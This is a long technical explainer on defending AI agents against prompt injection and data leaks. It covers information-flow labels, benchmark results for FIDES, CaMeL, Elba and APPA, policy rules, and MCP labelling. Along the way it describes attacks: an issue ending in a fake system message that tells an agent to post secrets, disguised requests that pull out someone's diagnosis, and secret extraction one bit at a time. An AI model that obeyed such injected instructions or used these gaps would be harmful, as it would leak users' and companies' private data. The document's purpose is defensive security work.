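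The same arithmetic applies to secrets. Suppose the triage agent is allowed to tell the public whether the private repository already contains a fix for a reported bug. Each reply reveals at most one bit, but a stranger can open as many issues as they like. With well-chosen reports, they could gradually work out which vulnerabilities the company has found but not yet fixed in public.

A short answer can also do a lot of damage by itself. If an agent asks whether an invoice is genuine and pays it when the answer is yes, an attacker who controls that one bit can get a fake invoice paid. Restricting answers prevents an attacker from inventing a new action, but the designer still has to consider what would happen if any one of the permitted answers were false.

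### Results on AgentDojo

In 2025, Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with four simulated environments (office work, travel, banking and Slack). Its attacks hide instructions in the data that tools return. The researchers used an attack in which the attacker knows which tools the agent has. They ran GPT-4o as both the planning model and the quarantined model, and averaged the results over five runs.

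Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES. With checks, none succeeded against either, once the researchers had excluded cases that the benchmark had wrongly counted as successes. The policy engine was therefore responsible for the complete protection. Hiding data in variables mainly helped the agent to finish more tasks while the engine was on, as these completion rates without an attack show:

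| Environment | Basic planner, no checks | Basic planner, checks | FIDES, no checks | FIDES, checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 64% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 50% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 65% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 64% | 48% |

With policy checks on, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner, averaged over the four environments. It did worse than the basic planner in the travel environment, where the policies allowed many tools to run in an untrusted context. The checks therefore didn't reduce the number of tasks the basic planner completed there, while FIDES still had to work with variables.

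GPT-4o often confused the variables' names or failed to query them. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, did much better. With o1 and checks on, FIDES's lead over the basic planner grew to 16 points. With checks off, FIDES trailed the basic planner by only 6.3 points with o1, compared with 23.7 points with GPT-4o. A better model thus recovers much of the performance lost by hiding data, but it can't complete a task that the policy forbids. For example, many of the banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policies were meant to stop.

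Hiding data can also lead an agent to act on too little information. In one AgentDojo banking task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. The planning model could see the amounts but not the descriptions, decided that a large payment was suspicious, and changed the password. The run counted as a success, and no policy forbade the change.

No attacks succeeded, but this depended on good labels. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, so by design no attack could arrive through a field labelled as trusted. A company has to label its data without knowing where attacks will come from. The tested version of FIDES also did not use constrained decoding, so these results do not show how well restricted answers work.

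*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing protected and unprotected agents by the tasks they complete is unfair to the protected ones. A protected agent fails a task if it attempts one forbidden action, while an unprotected agent may do anything, as if a person had approved every step. Real products often ask for that approval. Kolluri and colleagues also gave the planning model the labels and policies, and required it to explain why it needed to open a variable before opening it. With no human approvals allowed, their agent completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES.

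Accounts of CaMeL's results on AgentDojo differ widely. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it "effectively solves" the benchmark, in a passage that Willison quotes. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it eliminated nearly all attacks with comparable task performance. Kolluri and colleagues, however, put the loss of completed tasks for defences such as CaMeL and FIDES at up to 30%. According to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), CaMeL also used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an unprotected agent on the median task with GPT-4o.

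Later reruns showed larger losses. *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted CaMeL's published code and ran it on the full benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but without attacks CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. Adapting the code can introduce faults, so CaMeL's score may be too low.

The choice of policies probably explains much of the disagreement. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks with four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. CaMeL completed 13 to 17 tasks, depending on the model, with its data policies off, and 4 to 6 with them on. The policies reduced task completion much more than planning in advance did, at least on these tasks. All four models resisted every attack even with the policies off, so the attacks no longer distinguish the two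 settings.

### Subagents that keep their tools

A quarantined model without tools can summarise an email, but it can't follow a link in the email or look up a name. Zhou and colleagues propose Language-Based Agent Control, which lets the part of the agent that reads untrusted text keep its tools but restricts their use according to what that part has read.

The agent acts by writing short programs in Haskell, a language in which a program's type limits what effects it can have. A program of type "integer", for example, can calculate a number but can't write a file or contact a server. The developer gives each agent a set of permitted functions and a required type. Haskell's type checker checks each program before it runs. If the program could do anything its type doesn't allow, the checker rejects it and the model tries again. In tests of Zhou and colleagues' implementation, Elba, only 7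 of 2,688 runs failed because the model ran out of retries.

Types can also guarantee where data came from. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, an agent compiles bibliographies and may save only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The function that saves an entry accepts only values of type "trusted entry", and the only way to get such a value is to fetch it from DBLP. The agent can sort and filter the entries but can't invent one. In a test, none of 925 citations had a wrong author, year or identifier, compared with 19 of 1,002 from an ordinary agent with a search tool.

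A program can call the agent again to create a subagent for part of the task. The subagent has the same restrictions as its parent or stricter ones. For information-flow control, Elba uses LIO, an existing Haskell library. LIO applies a modern form of Biba's low-water mark, giving each running computation a current label and raising it as the computation reads data.

LIO can also run part of a program separately and seal the result with its label. For the email request, the main agent would start a subagent this way. The subagent could read the three emails and look up a project name it didn't recognise. Each tool call would be checked against the subagent's current label, so after reading the attacker's email it could not send mail to an outside address. The subagent would return the summary as a sealed value. The main agent would pass this value to the messaging tool without opening it,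 so the main agent's own label would not change.

Quarantine is therefore now a state that a subagent enters when it reads something untrusted, rather than a fixed role for a model with no tools. The label determines which tools the subagent can still use. In the worked example, a subagent that had read a stranger's issue could still search the public documentation but could not send a request to the coding agent.

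Elba completed 8 to 10 of the 21 Slack tasks with policies on, about twice as many as CaMeL, and 14 to 18 with policies off. Its policies still block a good deal of legitimate work, but the agent can do more before a policy stops it.

Because current models resist AgentDojo's attacks, Zhou and colleagues also simulated attacks that always take over the subagent. Whenever a subagent received an injection, they replaced its prompt with the data containing the attacker's text, so that it followed the attacker's instructions. They ran 735 trials on each of the four models. Between 16% and 42% of the attacks succeeded with policies off, and none succeeded with policies on. AgentDojo did count 29 successes across all the models with policies on, but these were harmless visits to a fixed web address. This is better evidence for the design than a test in which the model refuses the attack, because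 the protection came entirely from the software around the model.

The main agent was not under attack in these trials, and it would lose its protection if a developer showed it a subagent's answer without raising its label. LIO is meant to prevent that mistake. Zhou and colleagues proved that any property Haskell's type system guarantees for ordinary programs also holds for programs that call agents. The guarantee also covers the developer's own code if the developer writes the whole application in Haskell. Elba took about three times as long as CaMeL on AgentDojo, mainly because it queries a model again whenever new data arrives, while CaMeL plans only once.

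## Writing release rules and deciding when to ask the user

An agent with accurate labels can still do damage if nobody has decided which labels permit which actions, so the policy engine needs a rule for every tool.

### Two basic rules

Release rules can start from the two policies that Costa and colleagues check in their labelled planning loop. The trusted-action rule allows a consequential action only if the call and its arguments are trusted. The permitted-readers rule allows a message only if everyone who can read the channel is on the message's list of permitted readers.

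In the worked case, each rule stops things that the other allows:

| Event | Trusted action alone | Permitted readers alone |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's issue leads the triage agent to send a harmful job to the coding agent | Stops it | Allows it, because the job contains no secrets |
| A stranger's issue leads the agent to post private code | Stops it | Stops it |
| The agent has read only trusted files and posts private code by mistake | Allows it | Stops it |
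| An engineer asks the agent to publish a fix from the private repository | Allows it | Stops it |

The permitted-readers rule limits the damage from prompt injection but does not prevent it. A hijacked agent can send data only to people who were already allowed to read it. With both rules on, an agent can send a message only if no outsider influenced the message and every recipient is allowed to read it.

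That would also stop the triage agent from doing its job, since any answer to a public issue depends on a stranger's text. The company could apply the trusted-action rule to requests for the coding agent and rely on the permitted-readers rule for public comments. A stranger could then get the triage agent to post a misleading comment, such as one linking to a fake download, but could not get it to post private code.

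In Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, developers set release rules for each tool. One setting makes a tool refuse to run in an untrusted context, and another caps how confidential the context may be. In Microsoft's example, a triage agent reads a bug report that ends with a fake system message telling it to read a file of secrets and post the contents as a public comment. The framework lets the agent read the file, but this makes the context private, so the framework blocks the comment.

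Developers will forget to label some tools, so the defaults matter too. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) says that the framework treats output from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, but the documentation gives the default as untrusted and public, and describes this as failing closed. The documented default fails closed for integrity but not for confidentiality. If a developer forgets to label a tool that reads salary records, the permitted-readers rule will let the agent publish them.

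### Releasing data on purpose

The engineer's request to publish a fix is legitimate, so the rules need a way to grant it. Declassification is the deliberate release of information to readers whom its label excludes. Robust declassification, which Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers described in 2001, also requires that untrusted text cannot trigger the release.

Costa and colleagues point out that a system gets a form of this property by enforcing the trusted-action rule without the permitted-readers rule. Every release then happens in a trusted context, so they assume it is intentional. This assumption seems too strong, because they also note that models misinterpret requests and make unnecessary tool calls even when all the data is trusted. For example, an engineer who asks an agent to post a summary of the week's work may not have agreed to announce an unreleased product mentioned in it.

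Endorsement is the integrity equivalent of declassification. When a maintainer reviews and merges code that an agent wrote in response to a public issue, the company treats that code as trusted for release. The issue stays untrusted, and so does the agent's next patch. Endorsements and declassifications should apply only to specific data and a specific use, and the policy should state who may grant them.

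### A policy for posting to Teams

Microsoft has published a prototype policy for a tool that posts messages to a channel in Teams, its workplace chat service. The policy is in Rego, a language for rules that software can check. Before deciding, the engine looks up the integrity of the agent's context, the message's reader list and the channel's members. It then works out which members are missing from the reader list. The policy has four branches, and the first that applies decides the outcome:

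1. If the context is trusted, post the message.
2. If no channel member is missing from the reader list, post the message.
3. If the number of missing members is zero or more, ask the user, and list the people who would gain access.
4. Otherwise, refuse.

In Microsoft's sample call, the message says that the company will announce a new model on Friday. The context is untrusted, and two people are allowed to read the message. The second branch posts it if they are the channel's only members, but if the channel has a third member, the third branch asks the user first.

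The first branch never checks the reader list, so an agent with a trusted context may send anything to any channel. Suppose Priya's preview of the sales figures is labelled as trusted because she is a colleague, and Alex's agent mistakenly posts it in a channel that Marco reads. The policy would allow this. Microsoft uses the same two colleagues in an example of how labels prevent such a leak by email. A company that worries about mistakes as well as attacks should check the readers in every context and ask the user before a release.

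The second branch allows posts from an untrusted context, so an injection can send text to people who are allowed to read it. If another agent reads the channel, it should treat the post as untrusted. The third branch weakens Microsoft's claim that a prompt injection cannot trigger a release under this policy. An injection cannot release the data by itself, but it can make the agent request a release, which the user may approve.

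A failed member lookup could be worse. According to Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language*, the guide to Rego, a built-in function that fails returns "undefined" by default, and the engine carries on. But a set that a policy builds from a list is never undefined, and if the list is missing, the set is empty. Under these defaults, a failed lookup in Microsoft's policy would produce an empty set of channel members. No members would then be missing from the reader list, so the second branch would post the message as if everyone in the channel were allowed to read it. A lookup that returned only part of a long member list could cause the same mistake.

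The final refusal would not help, because the third branch's condition is always true and the engine never reaches the refusal. Microsoft's gateway runs Rego on the Regorus engine, which lets developers add their own functions. The outcome therefore depends on how the gateway handles an error in the lookup. Open Policy Agent also has a strict mode that halts on such errors. A safer policy would require at least one known channel member in the second branch and at least one missing member in the third. In an untrusted context, a failed lookup would then lead to a refusal.

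### What to show the user

To decide well, a user needs to know where the data came from, who would gain access to it and exactly what the agent will do. Microsoft suggests that approval dialogs highlight the first two. Its Agent Framework currently shows the name of the tool and the label that caused the block, and Microsoft calls these approvals "coarse". The Teams policy lists the new readers by user ID, a long string of letters and digits that few people would recognise.

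For the triage agent, a more useful prompt might look like this:

> **Post this comment on public issue 212?**
> "This crash is fixed in version 4.2, due on Tuesday."
> **Who will be able to read it:** anyone on the internet.
> **What the agent has read:** the release plan (staff only) and issue 212 (written by someone outside the company).

The policy engine should generate this prompt from the labels and the call, because a model influenced by an injection might describe a leak as routine. For the same reason, the user should see the full comment, not the model's summary. The engine can list everything in the agent's context, but it usually can't tell which source a particular sentence came from.

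The approval should cover only the call shown to the user. If the agent then changes the text or the destination, it needs a new approval. The user must also have the authority to release the data. An engineer who can read the security team's report on an unfixed vulnerability may not be allowed to publish it.

### Approval fatigue and blocked work

Microsoft warns that having people approve every consequential action "scales poorly" and makes them less vigilant. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025) adds that a company may not have enough people qualified to check. Neither source measured the effect, and *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) leaves it to future research. Many Claude Desktop users habitually choose "Always Allow", which suggests that the effect is plausible.

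Refusing everything doubtful can also stop an agent from doing harmless work. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that handled requests from outsiders. In one version, the software blocked every message to an unknown recipient unless the owner of the data consented, and the simulated owners ignored all requests for consent. Only 1.3% of the sensitive items leaked, but the agent completed none of its harmless tasks.

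Asking is worthwhile only if the answer is uncertain and the person can judge the request from what is on the screen. For the company's agents, the rules might be:

| Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Post a comment based only on public text | Run | It can't leak private data, and staff can delete it |
| Answer a stranger's issue after reading the private repository | Refuse, but save a draft for staff | Strangers could otherwise trigger any number of questions |
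| Publish a fix at an engineer's request | Ask a maintainer | It is rare, and the answer depends on the timing |
| Send free text from an issue to the coding agent | Refuse | The approver would have to spot a hidden injection |
| Send a credential anywhere outside | Refuse | Nobody should approve it |

The company can estimate how many questions these rules would send to users before it enforces them. Microsoft's framework has a dry-run mode that tracks labels and logs violations without blocking any calls. If the log suggests users would get 50 questions a day, the company should change the rules or the labels before enforcing them.

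Sometimes software can release part of the data without asking anyone. Summers and colleagues built FlowGuard, which enforces rules on data flow inside a database. One of their rules hides statistics about fewer than three people from public users, and FlowGuard drops only those rows and returns the rest. The database should return a notice that rows are missing, or the agent may present a partial answer as complete.

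### How a blocked agent can recover

Most systems tell a blocked agent only that the call is not allowed. The agent may then try different wording or read more files, but neither will help. Kravchenko and colleagues proved that if a call fails because the context is untrusted or a recipient lacks permission, reading more cannot fix it, because joining labels never loosens them.

Their system, APPA (Agentic Permissions Policy Algebra), lists the ways in which the agent could still proceed under the company's policy. In one of their examples, an agent wants to read a customer's support ticket and then file a public issue on GitHub. Reading the ticket would restrict the context to staff, so APPA stops the agent before it reads and offers several options:

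- **Clean the data.** Approved software removes the customer's details, and the agent reads the result.
- **Read the ticket in a separate branch.** A temporary copy of the agent reads the ticket and returns only what the policy permits. The main agent's label stays the same if the returned data is no more restricted than the main agent's context.
- **Accept the restriction.** The agent reads the ticket and gives up its ability to post publicly for the rest of the run. If it later needs to email somebody outside the permitted group, it can ask an authority to approve that one email.

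Other calls have a prerequisite. For instance, a company may require the agent to log a clearance before it sends contract terms to a client. If the log entry is missing, APPA reports this, and the agent can add it and retry.

A person, a fixed rule or another model can approve a call, within limits set by the policy. Each approval covers one exact call and leaves the labels unchanged, so an injection can't reuse it to send something else. But ten similar emails need ten approvals, which may bring back approval fatigue if a person approves them.

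A separate branch starts with the main agent's label, because otherwise it could release secrets that the main agent had already read. The main agent can restrict the branch's answer, as FIDES does with its quarantined model, but the answer may still be false. APPA doesn't undo anything the branch did, such as sending an email.

Before a call runs, APPA checks both the agent's current label and the label the call would produce. The second check matters for tools that both read and send data, such as a test tool that reads a confidential file and emails it to an outside lawyer in a single call. If APPA checked only the current label, it would find nothing confidential and allow the email. When a tool returns a result, APPA checks the labels again before the result reaches the model.

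### Casts and label laundering

Few companies can label all their tools at once. APPA marks data from an unlabelled tool as unknown, which is neither trusted nor untrusted, and lets the agent work with it until a rule needs the missing label. Registered software called a cast then assigns the label. If no cast is available, APPA refuses the call.

A faulty or manipulated cast could label a stranger's text as trusted or a secret as public. Each cast therefore has a ceiling, the most permissive label it may assign. For example, if the company's cast for wiki attachments has a ceiling of "untrusted, staff only", it can't label an attachment as trusted or public, even by mistake. APPA also combines the new label with the labels already in the context, so a cast can never loosen those.

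The ceiling limits laundering but does not prevent it. If the ceiling were "trusted, staff only", the cast could still mark a stranger's attachment as trusted. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that casts never allow a call that full labelling would block, but their proof assumes that each cast assigns a label at least as strict as the correct one. The company should therefore set low ceilings, especially for casts that use a model to classify text.

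Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA on 20 office scenarios of their own, running each one ten times with each of three models. With enforcement on, the agents completed 88–90% of the tasks, and none of the attacks succeeded. With enforcement off, they completed 90–92.5%, but 30–39.5% of the attacks succeeded. Recovery greatly increased task completion. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% of the tasks with the full system, 56.5% without separate branches, and 35% without the list of options.

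Two setups based on FIDES did much worse, completing 36–46% of tasks while 26–35% of attacks succeeded. This is weak evidence against FIDES, because Kravchenko and colleagues designed the scenarios to test APPA's features, and the FIDES policies had no rules on exact recipients or the order of steps. On a benchmark built by others, APPA again stopped every attack, but with DeepSeek V4 Flash and ordinary prompts it completed 64% of the tasks, compared with 72.5% for the simpler FIDES setup.

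### When the person asking is the attacker

Costa and colleagues trust the user's messages and treat replies to the user as inconsequential, so their standard loop checks only tool calls. This is reasonable for a personal assistant that only its owner can use, but not for an agent in a staff chat, where a contractor could ask about an unfixed vulnerability.

The company should label each request according to the authenticated person who sent it, and check each reply as a release to that person. Costa and colleagues' design allows this if the engine also checks the planner's final answer. APPA already treats replies this way, and if the policy forbids releasing something to a user, that user can't approve the release.

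Shim and colleagues studied an attacker who is not the agent's user but an outsider asking it for somebody else's data. In their example, Jane's agent knows about Mark's mental health diagnosis, and Mark's former wife, Emily, wants to find out what it is. An existing defence told the agent to check who was asking and get Mark's consent whenever it received a request for information. Emily can avoid this by making her request look like something else:

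- **Shared work.** She creates a shared page and asks the agent to fill in its section.
- **Deletion.** She lists true and false claims about Mark and asks the agent to delete the wrong ones. The claims that remain are true.
- **Two channels.** She emails the agent to reply only "completed", while a shared page tells it to write the details there.

Shim and colleagues ran these attacks with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent. They compared the existing defence with their own system, FLOWSEAL, which checks every outgoing tool call in software outside the agent's context:

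| Attack | Sensitive items leaked, existing defence | Sensitive items leaked, FLOWSEAL |
|---|---|---|
| Shared work | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Deletion | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Two channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

FLOWSEAL labels each record with its owner and tracks which records the agent has read. If the agent then writes to an unknown recipient, a separate model compares the text with those records and labels it "safe" or "blocked". The attacker can't message this model directly, but the model's mistakes still cause leaks. The tests did not cover prompt injection. FLOWSEAL completed 72% of harmless tasks, compared with 45% for the existing defence. But when the owner was willing to consent, FLOWSEAL shared the requested records only 33% of the time, compared with 67% for the existing defence, partly because it asked for consent less often.

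Shim and colleagues also state that FIDES leaves all policy enforcement to the language model, which would make it vulnerable to the same attacks. They did not test FIDES, and their description is wrong. In Costa and colleagues' labelled loop, the policy engine decides whether a call runs, and the model plays no part in that decision. Microsoft likewise describes its own version as one where the framework decides which of the model's attempted actions may happen.

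FIDES could stop all three attacks if its labels and rules were set correctly. Emily would not be on the reader list for Mark's diagnosis, so the engine would block the agent from writing it to a page she can read, however she worded the request. To stop the deletion attack, the permitted-readers rule would also have to cover deletions, because anyone who can see the page learns something from what the agent removes. If the application treated Emily as the agent's user, her request would count as trusted and the standard loop would not check the reply.

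An employee who is allowed to read the private code is harder to stop from releasing it. In a trusted context, Microsoft's Teams policy would let the agent post the code for them without asking anyone. The company can require a second person's approval for such releases, which APPA supports, but no check on the agent's calls will stop the employee from copying the code by hand.

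## Carrying labels and permissions through tool connections

Release rules check the labels on data, but most of an agent's data comes from tools that somebody else runs. The company's triage agent reads GitHub through GitHub's MCP server, and if it also uses a mailbox and a bug tracker, those may come from other vendors. The policy engine can apply its rules to a tool's output only if the tool's server sends labels or the company's own software adds them.

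The MCP project released a major revision of its specification on 28 July 2026. The revision improves the rules on who may call a tool but includes no label for what the tool returns.

### What the July 2026 specification fixes

In earlier versions of the Model Context Protocol, the software around the agent (the client) opened each connection with a handshake, and the server could assign a session ID. Both have been removed, according to the changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities in a metadata field called `_meta`, and the server handles it independently of earlier requests. The protocol's *Overview* (2026) also forbids servers from treating an open connection as a conversation, because a client may send unrelated requests over it.

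The project made this change so that any copy of a server can answer any request. As a result, a server can no longer use the connection to record that an agent has read a stranger's issue, so the client has to keep the context's label and attach it to each call. The server also can't withdraw dangerous tools partway through a run, because under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the list of tools may depend on the caller's credentials but not on earlier requests over the connection. If the triage agent should lose the power to create repositories once it has read an issue, the client or a gateway has to refuse the call.

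A server that needs to store something between calls, such as a shopping basket, returns a handle like "bsk_a1b2c3", and the model includes it in later calls. The handle is ordinary text in the model's context, so an injection could get the model to use a different one. The specification advises servers to check the caller's authorisation for the handle on every call, but this doesn't prevent the swap if the user has access to both baskets. A policy should therefore treat a handle like an email recipient and require it to be trusted. On a server without a login, anyone who has the handle can use it, so the handle also needs a confidentiality label.

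The revision also changes how a server asks for something during a call, such as a missing detail or the user's confirmation. It used to send the client a request of its own over an open connection. The exchange now has three steps:

1. The client calls a tool.
2. The server returns a result marked "input required", with its questions.
3. The client collects the answers and repeats the original call with the answers attached.

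A related rule, listed as final in the Model Context Protocol index of proposals, ties every server request to a client request, so the policy engine can trace each question to the call that caused it. The engine should check the repeated call as a new one, because that call sends the user's answers to the server. The database company Supabase welcomed the change because its tools can now ask users to confirm a query that would delete data. This confirmation is useful but can't replace the policy engine's own, because the database server has no record of what the agent has read elsewhere.

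The remaining changes concern logins. MCP uses OAuth, a common standard for giving a program limited access to an account. The user approves the connection at an authorisation server, which returns a code, and the client exchanges the code for an access token. An agent with many connections may deal with several authorisation servers. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) describes a mix-up attack, in which an attacker who controls one of these servers tries to get the client to send it a code or token issued by an honest server.

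To prevent this, an authorisation server should now identify itself in its response. Before exchanging the code, the client must compare this identifier with the issuer it recorded earlier. The server is not required to identify itself, so the client may have no identifier to compare, but the Model Context Protocol proposal behind the change allows for a stricter rule later.

Clients must also keep the credentials from each issuer separate and request each token for a particular MCP server. That server must reject tokens meant for other servers, and it must not pass the client's token to another service. These rules limit what an attacker can do with a stolen token, but they would not have stopped the attack through the Pacman repository, where the agent misused access that its owner had granted.

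### Whether the returned text can be trusted

The specification requires servers to "sanitize tool outputs" and advises clients to validate results before passing them to the model. Neither reliably removes a prompt injection, because the harmful part of a tool output, such as a bug report, may be an ordinary English sentence.

Validation works best when the server publishes an output schema, which describes the fields in a result and their types. The schema for a weather tool can require the temperature to be a number. But it may also define the conditions as text, and an instruction to the agent in that field would pass validation. The July revision allows a structured result to be any JSON value, so a valid result may be one long string.

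Results can carry metadata, but none of it is about trust. A piece of content may have an intended audience, a priority and a modification date. Tool lists and resources have a cache setting of "public" or "private", which only controls whether shared caches may store the response, so a policy engine should not treat it as a confidentiality label. Servers can also give their name and version, but the protocol doesn't verify these, and the specification advises against using them for security decisions.

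Microsoft points out that MCP also doesn't define a component that decides whether a tool call should run. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), warns that established defences do not adequately address some risks of such systems, including agents calling tools on their own initiative.

### Four hints about a tool's behaviour

Since March 2025, MCP servers have been able to attach four optional hints to each tool, as a Model Context Protocol post from March 2026 explains:

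| Hint | Meaning if true | Value if missing | What a client might do if true |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation |
| destructiveHint | Its changes may destroy something | True | Warn the user first |
| idempotentHint | The client can safely repeat the same call | False | Retry after a failure |
| openWorldHint | It deals with outside systems or people | True | Check the output for untrusted text |

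The defaults are the worst case, so a client should treat a tool without hints as one that may destroy data and contact outsiders. Many servers omit the hints, though, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults. When the post appeared, no MCP client let users filter tools by hint. The nearest equivalent was the read-only mode in GitHub's server, which about 17% of the server's users had turned on.

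The open-world hint comes closest to an integrity label, but it describes the tool, while a label describes a particular result. A tool that reads issues has the same hint whether it returns a maintainer's note or a stranger's prompt injection. "Outside" can also mean outside the company's network or outside the user's machine, depending on the deployment.

The hint also combines two dangers, reading untrusted text and sending data out. Model Context Protocol (2026), a version of the post dated three days earlier, discusses a separate "egressHint" for tools that can send data out. It also notes that no current hint identifies tools that read private data. A client therefore can't detect the lethal trifecta from the hints alone.

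### Hints from servers that may lie

A server can describe a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes the user's files. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, raised this problem when reviewers discussed the original proposal. He thought such descriptions would be very useful if clients could trust them, but wondered how clients would use them otherwise. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore everything an untrusted server declares about its tools, even their display titles.

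The project compromised by calling all of these declarations hints. Clients must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and each client decides how much weight to give them. This works for a company that runs its own servers. But according to the post, most clients trust a server once it is installed, so they may trust a server that a user found online as much as the employer's.

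The maintainers now ask whether a proposed annotation is a hint or a contract. A hint informs a decision and should remain useful even if some servers get it wrong. A contract has to be true for the decision to be safe, so the maintainers want the authorisation layer, the transport or the runtime to enforce it. For example, a hint can prompt a warning before a tool deletes files, but guaranteeing that a tool can't send data out requires network controls or a sandbox.

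By this test, security labels are contracts, because one false "trusted" label could let a stranger's text reach the coding agent. MCP could still carry such labels, but the client would have to decide which servers' labels to trust.

That decision is easier because a false label is dangerous only when it loosens the policy. The labels "untrusted" and "private" can only make the policy engine stricter, so a client can accept them from any server. It should accept "trusted" and "public" only from servers that the company has vetted. A hostile server could still use strict labels to block the agent's work, but not to get data out.

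### The proposal for trust and sensitivity labels

In November 2025, Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI wrote SEP-1913, a Specification Enhancement Proposal that would add security annotations to the data in MCP requests and results. A server could mark a result as private, rate its sensitivity as low, medium or high, and flag suspected malicious activity. It could also mark data from the open world and list the data's sources.

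Within a session, sensitivity could rise but never fall. A yes-or-no mark would stay on once any source had set it, and the list of sources would only grow. These rules are joins in Denning's sense, so label creep would occur here too. A "private" mark is also less specific than a list of readers, so the client would have to use the list of sources to work out who may see the data.

SEP-1913 has made little formal progress. The Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, which created an interest group in April 2026, lists it as a draft. The group can only recommend changes, and its open questions include whether tool responses should have annotations at all. In late November, SEP-1913 was still missing from the project's index of accepted and final proposals, although extensions for events and skills had become final. In *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, the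 contributor kapil8811 has proposed a Python library for SEP-1913, with categories for health, financial and personal data. Until the project adopts a standard, a company can't expect an off-the-shelf client to support such labels.

### Labels in the metadata field

Microsoft and GitHub have built prototypes without waiting for a standard. MCP lets anyone add keys to `_meta`, and clients ignore keys they don't recognise. Microsoft puts labels in the `_meta` of both tool calls and results, using JSONPath, a notation for pointing to part of a structured message.

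In a sample call that posts a message in Teams, the call as a whole is labeled untrusted and public. The message text has its own label, which marks it as trusted and lists two permitted readers. Any part without its own label inherits the label of the part that contains it, so the channel ID is untrusted and public. Because calls carry labels as well as results, a server can work out a result's label from the labels on the arguments and the data it consulted.

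A server can also publish a policy for each tool in `_meta`, such as the Rego policy for Teams. The policy is no more trustworthy than the server, since a hostile server could publish one that allows everything.

These labels protect an agent only if its client supports them. Other clients still work, but they don't check the labels. The client and server must also use the same key for the labels. GitHub's server initially used "ifc", whereas Microsoft's sample call uses "com.github.ifc/labels", so a client that reads only one key would miss labels stored under the other. Labels can also leak information. For example, the list of readers in Microsoft's sample call contains user IDs. A client should send such lists only to servers that need them.

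### The labelled GitHub server

GitHub's MCP server adds labels to its results if the user sets an option in the server configuration. *Package ifc*, the documentation for the code that defines them, gives these rules:

| Result | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| Issues in any repository | Untrusted | Same as the repository |
| Files and commits in a public repository | Untrusted | Public |
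| Files and commits in a private repository | Trusted | Private |
| Logs of automated jobs | Untrusted | Same as the repository |
| Branches and tags | Trusted | Same as the repository |
| Releases | Trusted | Same as the repository, but private if any is a draft |
| Security alerts | Untrusted | Always private |

Microsoft's post describes issues in private repositories as trusted, but the package labels all issues as untrusted. The package's rule is safer because an employee may have copied a customer's report into a private issue. But a report copied into a file in the same repository would still count as trusted.

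The package labels public code as untrusted because outsiders can contribute to it through pull requests. This is stricter than the company's own labels, which mark code as trusted once a maintainer has merged it. With GitHub's labels, reading the contribution guide would make the triage agent's context untrusted before it had read any issues. The coding agent's context would also become untrusted whenever it read the public product's code through the server, and a rule against consequential actions in an untrusted context would then stop its work. To avoid this, the company would need to add its own labels for merged code. If the coding agent reads a local copy of the repository instead, GitHub's server adds no label, and the client has to supply one.

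Each tool result gets a single label, even if it lists issues from many repositories, because all the items share the agent's context. If a search returns one private issue among 20 public ones, the entire result is therefore labeled private. Separate labels for each item would still be useful to a planner like FIDES.

The server doesn't enforce anything. It also doesn't list the readers of private data, so the client has to look up on GitHub who can read the repository before the agent releases that data.

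Even specialists can get these labels wrong. *Add ifc label for search_issues tool* (gokhanarkan, 2026) proposed a change to the server that at first labelled a search result as public if any matching repository was public. One public match would have made the private matches look safe to publish. The tests passed because the author had written them to treat this label as correct, and an automated review found three other problems but missed this one. A colleague noticed the mistake, and the author corrected it before merging the change in May 2026.

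The author also proposed labelling every repository search as public, because the person searching already had access to the results. But one person's access doesn't mean that everyone may see them. The package now applies the joined label to those searches as well.

Two practical problems remained in the merged version. If the server couldn't find out whether a repository was private, it left the label out, so a client that treats unlabelled results as public could publish private data. Labelling could also be slow. A search that returned issues from 30 private repositories needed 60 extra requests to GitHub, because the server had to look up each repository's visibility and its collaborators separately. The current design doesn't look up who can read the data until the agent tries to release something, which should avoid about half of those requests.

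### A gateway for unmodified servers

Microsoft has released an open-source gateway for servers that don't provide labels. It sits between these servers and the client, labels their results, and publishes policies for their tools. A client can call the gateway's policy tool to find out whether to allow, refuse or ask about a call.

The gateway supports some of the tools in Work IQ, Microsoft's servers for workplace data such as mail and Teams messages. A company has to configure it for other tools. The client must also request the decision and act on it, so connecting an ordinary client to the gateway is not enough.

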